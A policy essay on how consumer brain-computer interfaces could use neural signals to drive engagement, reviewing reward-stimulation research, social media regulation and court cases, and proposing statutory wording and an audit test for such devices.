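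Bublitz and colleagues expect consumer neurotechnology to use brain data to encourage longer and more frequent use, as other digital products already do with the data they have. They say users often regret overusing digital products, but concede that the evidence on many of the effects is inconclusive. The best experiments on overuse involve social media, and researchers have yet to repeat them with BCIs.

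### A closed loop that chooses what comes next

Closed loops are already on sale for other purposes. NextSense began shipping earbuds in early 2026 that use six EEG sensors to follow brain activity during sleep and respond with precisely timed sounds, which the company says deepen sleep. The buyer wants deeper sleep, so the loop and its user have the same aim. A maker could keep most of the hardware and give the software a different one, such as longer listening. The loop would then work like this:

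1. The app plays an item and records the user's EEG.
2. The decoder turns the recording into an estimate of engagement.
3. The software compares the estimate with its prediction and corrects its model of this user.
4. It uses the corrected model to predict her response to each item it could play next.
5. It plays the item with the highest predicted value, and the cycle starts again.

The result depends on what "value" means in the last step. Suppose a woman puts on her headphones at nine in the evening, and the app can play either a Spanish lesson or clips about a celebrity trial. The figures in this example are invented.

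| Prediction | Trial clips | Spanish lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, from 0 to 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Listening time | 24 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chance that she will say tomorrow it was what she wanted | 30% | 80% |

An algorithm that maximises engagement plays the clips, while one that maximises her later approval plays the lesson. The second algorithm should still learn to play the clips on evenings when she would be glad of some gossip.

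A maker could also mix the two aims. If engagement has a weight of *w* and later approval has a weight of 1 − *w*, the clips score 82*w* + 30(1 − *w*) and the lesson scores 64*w* + 80(1 − *w*). The clips score higher only when *w* is above about 0.74. A company that claims to balance engagement against users' wishes has to set this weight somewhere in its software, and a regulator can ask for it.

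Even a well-meaning company's software will get much better at predicting engagement than at predicting approval, because it will have far more data on engagement. A decoder that produces one value a minute gives 30 readings from a half-hour session, while a user asked the next day whether they approve of the session gives at most one answer, and often none. Attention is also a poor measure of enjoyment, since people attend closely to things that worry or anger them.

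It is less clear how much the electrodes would add. Video and music services already learn a great deal from what people skip and finish. An EEG could supply information even while the user does nothing, and it might detect fading attention before she leaves the app. The app could then switch to something more gripping in time to keep her, which would be hard for a service that records only her taps.

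Present headsets may not be good enough to judge one person's engagement or mood within minutes, as a system that adapts to its user would have to. *Mind the gap* (Portillo-Lara, Tahirbegi and colleagues, 2021), a review of EEG-based BCIs from Imperial College London, describes research that used EEG to gauge audience engagement and predict how many people would watch a programme. That is easier, because averaging over many viewers removes much of the noise. The complexity of human emotions also remains a significant challenge for systems that classify mood, according to the review. Games companies are interested nonetheless. The review lists monitoring players' engagement and matching a game to the player's emotional state among the uses that companies have said they are investigating.

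### Neuroadaptive overfitting

A loop can also drift from its user's interests even when its designers mean well. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this neuroadaptive overfitting, in which a system keeps adapting its assistance to improve a short-term measure while the user's lasting goals suffer. The warning sign is that the short-term measure rises while progress toward a goal that the user or a clinician specified beforehand falls.

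If the software in a robotic aid for relearning to use an arm after a stroke is set to increase the number of exercises completed, it may make the robot do more of the lifting. The patient then completes more exercises but may recover less, because relearning a movement requires effort and errors, and the robot's help reduces both. In a speech BCI, the same process could produce fluent sentences that the user accepts quickly but did not quite mean.

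Nagarajan sets two conditions so that the term doesn't cover every bad design. First, the assistance has to change over repeated use in response to the user. A robot that always lifts too much is over-assisting, which is a different fault. Second, the damage has to come from the way the system assists, not from errors in decoding the signal. To separate these two causes, Nagarajan suggests running different versions of the assistance on the same decoded signals and comparing the results. Researchers could then reduce the assistance and see how much of the user's improvement remains.

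The paper presents no new data and deals with assistive and clinical devices without discussing consumer engagement, but its definition also fits the headphones above. Suppose that over two months the app raises average listening (P) from 20 to 32 minutes an evening, while the share of evenings that users say they spent as they wanted (G) falls from 70% to 55%. If G does not fall this way in a randomly chosen group with the same headphones and a selection method that never adapts, the adaptation probably caused the drop. Companies routinely run experiments of this kind to increase engagement, so they would mainly need to add a question about what users wanted.

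Nagarajan proposes varying the speed of assistance. The system would act at once when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives or ask for a quick confirmation when the intention is less clear, and stop to ask when an error could do real damage. A content app could apply this by asking before it plays past a time the user set. Nagarajan warns against slowing everything down, because fast assistance reduces fatigue and makes many BCIs practical.

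### Electrodes in the reward system

Research on reward stimulation began when a rat kept returning to the spot where James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, had been stimulating its brain, as *On ‘modified human agents’* recounts. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and in 1954 they reported that animals with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed it repeatedly. In later experiments, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats ran uphill over hurdles or crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and with unlimited access some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they dropped from exhaustion.

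Other rats did much better with the current always on. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats whose same pathway was stimulated continuously for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within three weeks and later gained weight. The paper says this refutes the old belief that such stimulation makes rats starve, but these rats could not control the stimulation. In the older experiments, the rats starved because they kept choosing the lever over food. Together, the studies suggest that much of the danger lies in letting an animal earn each burst of stimulation by its own action.

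Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave a few patients this kind of control. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying to rid him of his attraction to men, which doctors now regard as unethical. B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an earlier experiment in which Heath's group put electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain, gave him a lever and a button, and varied which electrodes they activated.

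Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure and warmth, but his account doesn't quote B-19 saying so. B-19 would probably also have pressed the button 1,500 times if the stimulation made him want more of it without liking it much.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes the clearest human case of compulsive use. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the right thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also caused erotic sensations, and she could adjust its strength with a dial. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, but soon demanded it back. Over two years, she also had attacks of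 anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the report at length.

She meets any sensible definition of addiction, and Portenoy and his co-authors concluded that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". A single case can't show how often this happens. A hardware limit on the current and a lock that she could set in advance might both have helped her when she tried to stop.

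Surgeons have since implanted deep brain stimulators in many thousands of people, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and compulsive self-stimulation has remained very rare. Patients generally don't get a burst of current each time they press a button. The brain areas stimulated differ too, but even stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a small, deep brain structure central to wanting, has not simply produced pleasure. When doctors in Germany stimulated it in people with severe depression, the patients usually could not tell whether the current was on, but one remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and went the next day, and another said she would like to take up bowling again.

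Changes in behaviour that patients did not seek are more common. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* reports that 67% of surveyed Parkinson's centres had seen new impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, after surgery. This figure doesn't show how many patients were affected, and only 13% of the centres used consistent, formal tests. But in one large study, existing disorders disappeared in 69% of patients after surgery, probably because stimulation lets patients take less dopamine medication. Robinson and Berridge note that up to 45% of patients on some of these drugs may develop strong new urges. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a review from March 2026, attributes new addictive behaviour after surgery mainly to misplaced electrodes or to doctors not reducing the medication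 enough.

In small trials, deep brain stimulation for obsessive compulsive disorder has produced hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* lists it in three of eight patients in one trial and, briefly, in four of eight in another. In a third trial, doctors remedied it by adjusting the stimulation. The buyer of a consumer stimulator has no doctor to notice such a change, and a hypomanic user may feel too well to report it.

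### What consumer stimulators can reach

No consumer stimulator now on sale is known to activate the deep reward circuits the way these electrodes did. The current from headsets like Mave's is too diffuse to target a deep structure, and most other consumer stimulators stimulate peripheral nerves. Even the magnetic stimulators used in clinics can't reach the nucleus accumbens directly.

Ultrasound can alter the brain's response to reward without surgery. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) aimed ultrasound through the skulls of 26 healthy volunteers at the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. It changed how the volunteers' brains responded to rewards and how they learned from them. The researchers note that the effects of some ultrasound protocols last for hours after the device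 is off. In monkeys, ultrasound aimed at another part of the reward system increased the motivation to work for rewards, according to *Depression in neurodegenerative disease*.

Targeting the brain's reward circuit can apparently reduce cravings or create them, depending on the settings and on who is using the device. Doctors have aimed ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens, part of that circuit, to treat addiction. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that cravings fell by about 90% in people with severe opioid addiction. Seven of eight were abstinent after 30 days and five of eight after 90. These figures may overstate the benefit, because everyone knew they were receiving the treatment and sham-controlled trials have not yet produced results.

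These studies used specialised equipment, and the addiction trials relied on MRI to aim the beam. Several companies want to make the technology much more widely available. Nudge's *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach* (2025) describes a device that would stimulate deep brain regions without surgery and might eventually benefit "billions" of people. In March 2026, Fox News reported that OpenAI was investing in Merge Labs, a start-up interested in ultrasound and co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also reported that experts thought real-world applications were still years away.

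Legislators could use those years to fill a gap in the safety standards. *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* cites an expert consensus on safe ultrasound levels that covers heating and mechanical effects on tissue, but a home device could stay within those levels and still change what its owner wants.

Turchin and Denkenberger make the most extreme forecast in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018). "Wireheading" is slang for stimulating one's own reward system. They fear an epidemic worse than the American opioid crisis if people learn to build devices for this at home. They wrongly attribute a finding about cocaine to Olds and Milner's 1954 paper, which was about electrical stimulation. They also concede that the reward regions are hard to reach because they lie deep in the brain, and that societies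 have usually coped with new addictions that spread slowly. Ultrasound makes the depth of these regions less of an obstacle, but this falls far short of showing that an epidemic is likely.

### The comparison with opioids

The comparison between BCIs and opioids spread widely in 2021, after the Imperial College review came out. Gizmodo's *Brain-Computer Implants Will Let Corporations Mine Your Thoughts for Cash, Researchers Warn* said the researchers foresaw technology "as addictive as opioids".

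The review makes a much weaker claim. In a single sentence, Portillo-Lara and colleagues write that using neurotechnology to modulate personality and emotion could lead to severe health problems through misuse and addiction, "analogous to the ongoing opioid epidemic". They don't estimate how addictive any device is, and their review is about EEG headsets, which only record brain activity. The only source they cite for the sentence, Volkow and Koroshetz's *The role of neurologists in tackling the opioid epidemic* (2019), is about pain, opioid addiction and health care, and offers no evidence about devices.

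In AIP Publishing's press release *Bleak Cyborg Future from Brain-Computer Interfaces if We're Not Careful* (2021), co-author Rylie Green says that some patients refuse to have their devices removed when a trial ends, because the devices have become part of them. Rita Leggett depended on her implant as other people depend on glasses, and she was distressed because she had lost something that helped her. Treating that attachment as a symptom of addiction would be a misreading, and it would give companies an excuse to take devices back.

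Opioids are a poor pharmacological comparison for any consumer BCI now on sale. They act directly on receptors in the brain, cause physical withdrawal and can stop a person breathing, whereas a recording headset affects the brain only through what its user sees and hears. The comparison becomes reasonable for a device that stimulates the reward circuits and in which the user, or an algorithm designed to increase use, controls when the next burst comes. The early marketing of opioids is perhaps a more useful parallel. Purdue Pharma admitted in 2007 that it had misled doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction, and a company selling stimulators could similarly claim they were safe before anyone had tested for harm.

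### Harm so far, and the case against the word "addiction"

Nobody appears to have published a case of compulsive use of a consumer BCI. The documented compulsions and mood changes come from implants and medication. The danger from content loops and home ultrasound is an extrapolation. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because these products have few users and hardly anyone has studied them. Bublitz and colleagues found few studies of what using neurotechnology feels like, particularly outside medicine, and say the long-term mental effects of repeated non-medical stimulation are largely unknown. They think this uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, because buyers can't make an informed decision about an unmeasured risk.

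Sceptics question whether addiction is the right concept here. Some deny that even drug use is compulsive, because people with addictions respond to incentives and many quit without treatment. Robinson and Berridge accept those facts but argue that behaviour can involve choice and still be compulsive. A person may resist an unusually strong urge many times and eventually give in, much as a starving person would with food.

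A narrower objection applies better to consumer BCIs. Psychiatrists officially recognise very few non-drug addictions, chiefly gambling and, in the World Health Organization's classification, gaming. Critics of extending the list say that researchers take questionnaires designed for drug users, replace the drug with a hobby, and diagnose enthusiasts as addicts. Robinson and Berridge cite brain-scan studies in which compulsive gamblers' reward systems reacted unusually strongly to gambling cues, but they suspect that some people are already especially vulnerable, so the scans cannot show how much the product contributed. There is also a commercial reason for doubt, since many people stop wearing fitness trackers within months. A headset maker is more likely to worry about customers losing interest than about customers who can't stop, though that worry might lead it to add streaks that reward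 daily use.

The sceptics are probably right about headbands and headphones, but a law on engagement-driven design can still apply to features that increase use while fewer users say they spent the time as they wanted. That test covers someone who loses 20 minutes a day to a streak she no longer cares about, even though no psychiatrist would call her an addict. Devices that can reach the brain's reward circuits need a stricter rule, because the woman with the thalamic electrode knew she wanted to stop and could not.

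## Limiting engagement-driven design: what social media rules have achieved

Legislators have tried for several years to limit streaks, endless feeds and recommendation software on social media. Most of their rules are too new to judge, and courts have blocked some of them. Researchers know more about what happens when people use social media less, which gives a rough idea of how much a successful rule could help.

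### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) reports the most useful experiment for someone drafting rules. The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one randomly chosen group to cut its use for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that these apps are habit-forming.

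Another randomly assigned group got a tool for setting their own daily limits in advance. They weren't paid to use it, but their phone use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. People who always used their phones as planned would have had no reason to set a binding limit.

To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, the economists built a model in which temptation makes people value an hour on an app more in the moment than they did when planning ahead. The payments show how strongly use responds to money, and the limits show how much less use people choose when they decide in advance. When they removed temptation from the model and let habits adjust, modeled use fell by 31%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and applies to phone apps, not headsets. It also implies that people wanted to spend most of the time they spent on the apps, so a law that simply cut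 total time would take away a lot that they value.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether find small gains in well-being. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues enrolled 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People who deactivated also knew less about the news. A much larger study before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, found improvements in emotional well-being of 0.06 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively.

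Some reviews find no significant effect. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of social media abstinence with 4,674 participants and found none on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Participants in all these experiments knew they were taking a break from social media, and most breaks lasted no more than a few weeks, so the studies can't rule out larger effects from years of use.

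The dispute over adolescents is harder to settle because most of the large experiments enrolled adults. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in Nature, replied that most of the evidence is correlational and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to go online more. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it.

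Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook had no algorithmic feed in 2004, so the study provides little evidence about the designs that legislators now want to restrict.

A small average effect may still hide serious harm to a minority. But regretted use is a better basis for BCI rules than mental illness, because a regulator can measure it within weeks and, if users were assigned at random, a company can't dismiss the finding as a correlation.

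### Rules from disclosure to age limits

| Option | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's AB 56 requires health warnings for users under 18 | Due to start in January 2027 |
| User choice | The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms offer a feed that does not rely on profiling | In force |
| Protective defaults | Meta's settlement with US states sets a two-hour daily limit for under-18s | Announced in August 2026, subject to court approval |
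| Limits on named features | The European Commission's DSA case against TikTok over infinite scroll and autoplay | Preliminary finding of breach, February 2026 |
| Limits on engagement-driven feeds | New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 | New York's takes effect 180 days after final rules; an appeals court upheld most of California's in 2025, and further challenges followed |
| Ban on manipulation | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | In force since February 2025 |
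| Duty towards the user | Vermont's design code for children's online services | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Minimum age | Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts | In force since December 2025 |

Disclosure is the cheapest option, but it leaves the product unchanged and is open to legal challenge in the US. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms show young users health messages, on the ground that it compelled speech. A warning that a BCI's streaks may encourage overuse would probably achieve little. Requiring makers to disclose what their adaptive software maximises would be more useful, since researchers and journalists could act on the information even if buyers ignored it.

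Limits and defaults work only if they are hard to dismiss. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they could enter a passcode to continue. Internal figures disclosed in Kentucky's lawsuit show that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The participants in *Digital Addiction* cut their use far more, probably because they wanted a limit and had to set it ahead of time. Under the Meta settlement, only a parent can lift the default limit, which may make it much more effective than TikTok's. Adults who use headsets have no parent to enforce a limit, so theirs has to rely on a decision they made earlier.

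Restrictions on particular features have some experimental support. In a 2025 study of 76 Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less per day and in shorter sessions when the researchers turned autoplay off. The sample is small, and Netflix is not a social network, but the result fits the idea that a pause gives people a chance to stop.

The European Commission has gone furthest in limiting engagement-driven design. In 2024 it opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Less than four months later, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. The Commission had opened a wider case against TikTok in February 2024, and took two years to reach a preliminary view that the platform's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services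 Act. It also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global turnover.

The DSA covers online platforms, so a headset maker whose app hosts no content from other users would fall outside it. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on manipulative and addictive design, could fill this gap. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the law, so it is unlikely to bind anyone for some years.

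A list of banned features also goes out of date. A maker that had to remove its streak could replace it with a virtual garden that wilts when the user skips a day. New York and California instead regulate the software that selects what users see next. Their laws define an addictive feed roughly as one that recommends content based on information about the user or the device, and require parental consent before a platform can show one to a minor. In an experiment that gives some idea of the effect, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months in 2020. These users spent about a fifth less time on the site than those who kept the algorithmic feed, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

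These laws restrict personalisation, whatever its aim. That may be a tolerable shortcut for a feed, but it would stop a BCI from working properly, because a decoder has to be tailored to its user and a closed loop that helps someone sleep has to respond to that person's brain. A BCI rule therefore has to restrict adaptation according to its aim.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies if distortion is either the objective or the effect, so a company can't avoid it just by showing that it didn't intend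 the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's recitals name machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe a game headset that covertly trains the player's brain to reveal private information such as bank details. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, argues that the Act affects AI-assisted neurotechnology so substantially that new "neurorights" may be unnecessary.

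The Act's ban seems unlikely to cover most engagement-driven design. Elizalde Carranza explains that the Act applies to AI systems, which can infer from their inputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore usually cover a trained decoder but not a streak counter. The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a pair of EEG headphones keeps a woman listening 12 minutes longer each evening than she wanted to. She loses about 73 hours a year, but a court might well not call that "significant harm", and the maker would say that she could have taken the headphones off. The ban is best suited to extreme cases, and ordinary ones need a lower threshold.

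### What Australia's age limit has done

Australia's law requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first data from a long-term study by the country's online safety regulator. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December 2025 to 42.1% in March 2026. The share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) adds that the fall in accounts was statistically significant for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

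The law regulates accounts, and it has reduced account holding more than use. In relative terms, account holding fell by a fifth and use by a twentieth.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 from before Australia's under-16 social media ban until three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Around 15–19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, and 9–29% had used someone else's. Only about two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use among the younger teenagers would otherwise have risen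 too, the ban reduced it slightly more than the raw figures suggest, though the sample is too small to rely on.

The regulator blames weak age checks by the platforms and is investigating five platforms. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double. The government has also defended the policy by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. There is little sign yet that children are moving to chatbots instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in chatbot use. In December, Meta said the ban had affected 1.5 million of its Australian teen accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. That figure is for accounts rather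 than people, and some of the owners will have opened new ones.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that online harms come from design choices such as autoplay and persistent notifications. According to NE Herald, his office warned that blocking children is not an effective long-term solution.

An age limit would be easier to apply to a BCI than to a website, because a shop can check a buyer's age when it sells a $499 headset, although it can't stop a parent from passing the headset on. One of the better arguments for age limits on social media is that people use it partly because everyone else does. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that students had to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. This argument carries less weight for BCIs, because people mostly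 use focus and sleep headsets alone, so a child who goes without one misses little. The stronger case for an age limit on BCIs is UNESCO's point that young brains are still developing, which matters most for stimulators.

### The 2026 trials over addictive design

American courts have acted faster than most legislatures. The first case by an individual to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded her $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

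Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers based their case on the platforms' design. The jury agreed that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users about the risks. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. The lawyers' argument could fail if the appeals court decides that the harm came from the videos and not from the features that served them.

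A New Mexico jury had found against Meta a day earlier, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of misleading the public about dangers to children on its platforms, including sexual exploitation. A state can bring a deception claim like this without proving that a feature made any particular child ill.

The largest result came from a proposed settlement with Meta that covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It ended a federal trial of claims by a group of states eight days after the trial began on 18 August 2026. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the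 guaranteed payments would average roughly 0.6% of that per year, which the company could afford without changing its product.

The required design changes may matter more. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must block under-18s from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block, silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed without personalisation. The daily limit drops from two hours to one if other platforms accept similar terms. An independent auditor has wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

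The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more action is still needed on the underlying data practices. This criticism is fair, and it would be more serious for a BCI, because the data would make engagement-driven design unusually effective.

Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that Meta settled in October with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles case, leaving Snap as a defendant.

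A BCI maker would have less protection from lawsuits than Meta, since its decoder, scores and stimulation are its own work, not users' posts. But lawsuits are a poor main tool for regulating this industry. Kaley was an adult by the time a jury heard about her childhood, and a company with 21 employees would probably have closed by then or be bankrupted by the verdict. Most people who lose 20 minutes a day also have no injury worth suing over.

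### A ban for neural signals, with wording

A rule for BCIs can be narrower than a ban on addictive design, because it can target the use of neural signals to keep someone on a product:

> A maker must not use recordings of a user's nervous-system activity, or estimates of the user's attention, mood or fatigue based on body measurements, to choose, time or adjust content, notifications, rewards or stimulation in order to get the user to use a product for longer or more often.

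> A maker shall not use such recordings or estimates in a way that both increases the time or frequency of use and reduces the share of users who say they spent the time as they wanted.

> The first paragraph does not apply to longer use that the user has chosen as a goal and can cancel at any time.

> The maker shall keep records of each adaptive system's objective, the measures it used to judge changes to that system, and the results of its experiments. It shall keep these records for three years and give them to an auditor on request.

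The first paragraph covers purpose. The second, which covers effect, is necessary because a system can drift towards longer sessions even when its designers are aiming at something else, as in the neuroadaptive overfitting Nagarajan describes. The exception protects products such as a sleep headband, whose owner may want to wear it for an extra hour of sleep. The wording also covers webcams that estimate attention.

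An auditor could test compliance in three steps:

1. Read the objective. The auditor looks for any term that rises with minutes, sessions or renewals, including indirect ones such as "predicted return tomorrow". The auditor also checks which measures managers used to approve new versions, because a company can write a harmless objective and then keep only the versions that increase use.
2. Swap the signals. The auditor reruns stored sessions through the software, first with the user's real signals and then with signals from an unrelated moment. If the software makes the same choices both times, the neural data has no effect on them. If the real signals consistently lead to choices with longer predicted use, the maker has to explain why.
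3. Run a trial. The maker randomly assigns users to the normal product or to a version that ignores neural signals when choosing what comes next. The auditor compares time of use after two months, and asks a random sample of each group whether they spent the previous day's session as they wanted.

The table shows how the third step might come out for three products, using invented figures.

| Product | Minutes a day without and with neural signals | Users who say they spent the time as they wanted | Result |
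|---|---|---|---|
| Focus playlist | 40 and 46 | 66% and 74% | Passes |
| Evening content feed | 20 and 32 | 70% and 55% | Breaches the second paragraph |
| Game | 30 and 38 | 68% and 67% | No clear fall in approval, so the objective decides |

Detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 55% would require about 160 users in each group of the trial, and detecting a fall to 65% would require about 1,400. These figures assume one answer per user, a conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A firm that has sold 20,000 headsets could run either trial, but one with 500 customers could detect only the larger fall and would have to rely mainly on the first two steps.

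Companies would try to improve their scores. A maker could survey users only after pleasant sessions, so the auditor should choose when to ask. People who dislike the product may quit and drop out of the survey, so the auditor should also count how many left each group. The test's most serious weakness is that a stimulator that can change how much its users want or like something may also change their survey answers. A user in a stimulated good mood might approve of almost anything, so the test should not be the only safeguard for a device that can reach the reward circuits.

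### Fiduciary duties for neurotechnology

A duty of loyalty would cover designs that a rule's drafters didn't foresee. Lawyers and doctors owe such fiduciary duties because their clients and patients share sensitive information and can't easily check the work. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want the same duties to apply to brain foundation models. They argue that the imbalance is even greater with a BCI, since users can't observe how the software interprets their signals. Privacy laws don't solve this, in their view, because they control who sees the data but do little about subtle nudges or gradual changes in the brain.

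One proposal sets out three duties. Loyalty requires the system to act entirely for the user's benefit, care requires competence and caution, and confidentiality restricts what can be done with the signals. The proposal's example is a robotic arm that reads both a paralysed person's deliberate intentions and the unconscious preparation that comes before a movement. The unconscious signals help the arm move fluently, but someone could also exploit them to steer the person's choices towards a third party's profit.

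Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building these duties into the technology through suitable training and a "guardian model", a separate model that oversees the one interpreting the brain signals. They add that legislation, oversight bodies and changes in corporate governance would have to support these measures. The argument for building the duties in is that a closed loop can respond within milliseconds, so no human supervisor could review each response.

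The maker would still train the guardian model. If the maker defines the user's benefit as "time spent happily engaged", the guardian will approve an engaging feed. The legal duty therefore has to rest on the company, which users can sue and regulators can fine. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another difficulty in their 2019 paper on social media, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that earns money from engagement can't faithfully serve both shareholders and users. This objection is strong against a company funded by advertising but much weaker against one that sells headphones, since that company can make money while treating its customers well.

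The closest existing laws impose duties of care toward children. Vermont's design code will require covered online services to avoid designs that foreseeably cause compulsive use by minors. Judges have little experience of applying such a standard to software, and small makers would struggle to know in advance what it allows. A BCI law could include a general duty not to use neural signals against the user's interests and count any violation of the specific ban as a breach of that duty. Makers would then know that the most likely abuse is illegal, and a regulator could still act against unexpected ones.

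### The free-speech objection

US makers would argue that choosing songs, videos or game levels is speech, and they have good precedents. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression. But in *Moody* the Court did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' online behaviour. That leaves room to argue that software that only follows behaviour does not express its maker's views.

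The California litigation shows how much a rule's wording matters. A district judge blocked SB 976's restrictions on when platforms may send minors notifications and its requirement that companies publish figures on their young users. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court refused to block the feed rule as a whole but did block the requirement to hide like counts by default, because it singled out particular content. By the same reasoning, a court could block a law that forbade an app from displaying a streak, since a streak is also a number on a screen. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges to the feed rule.

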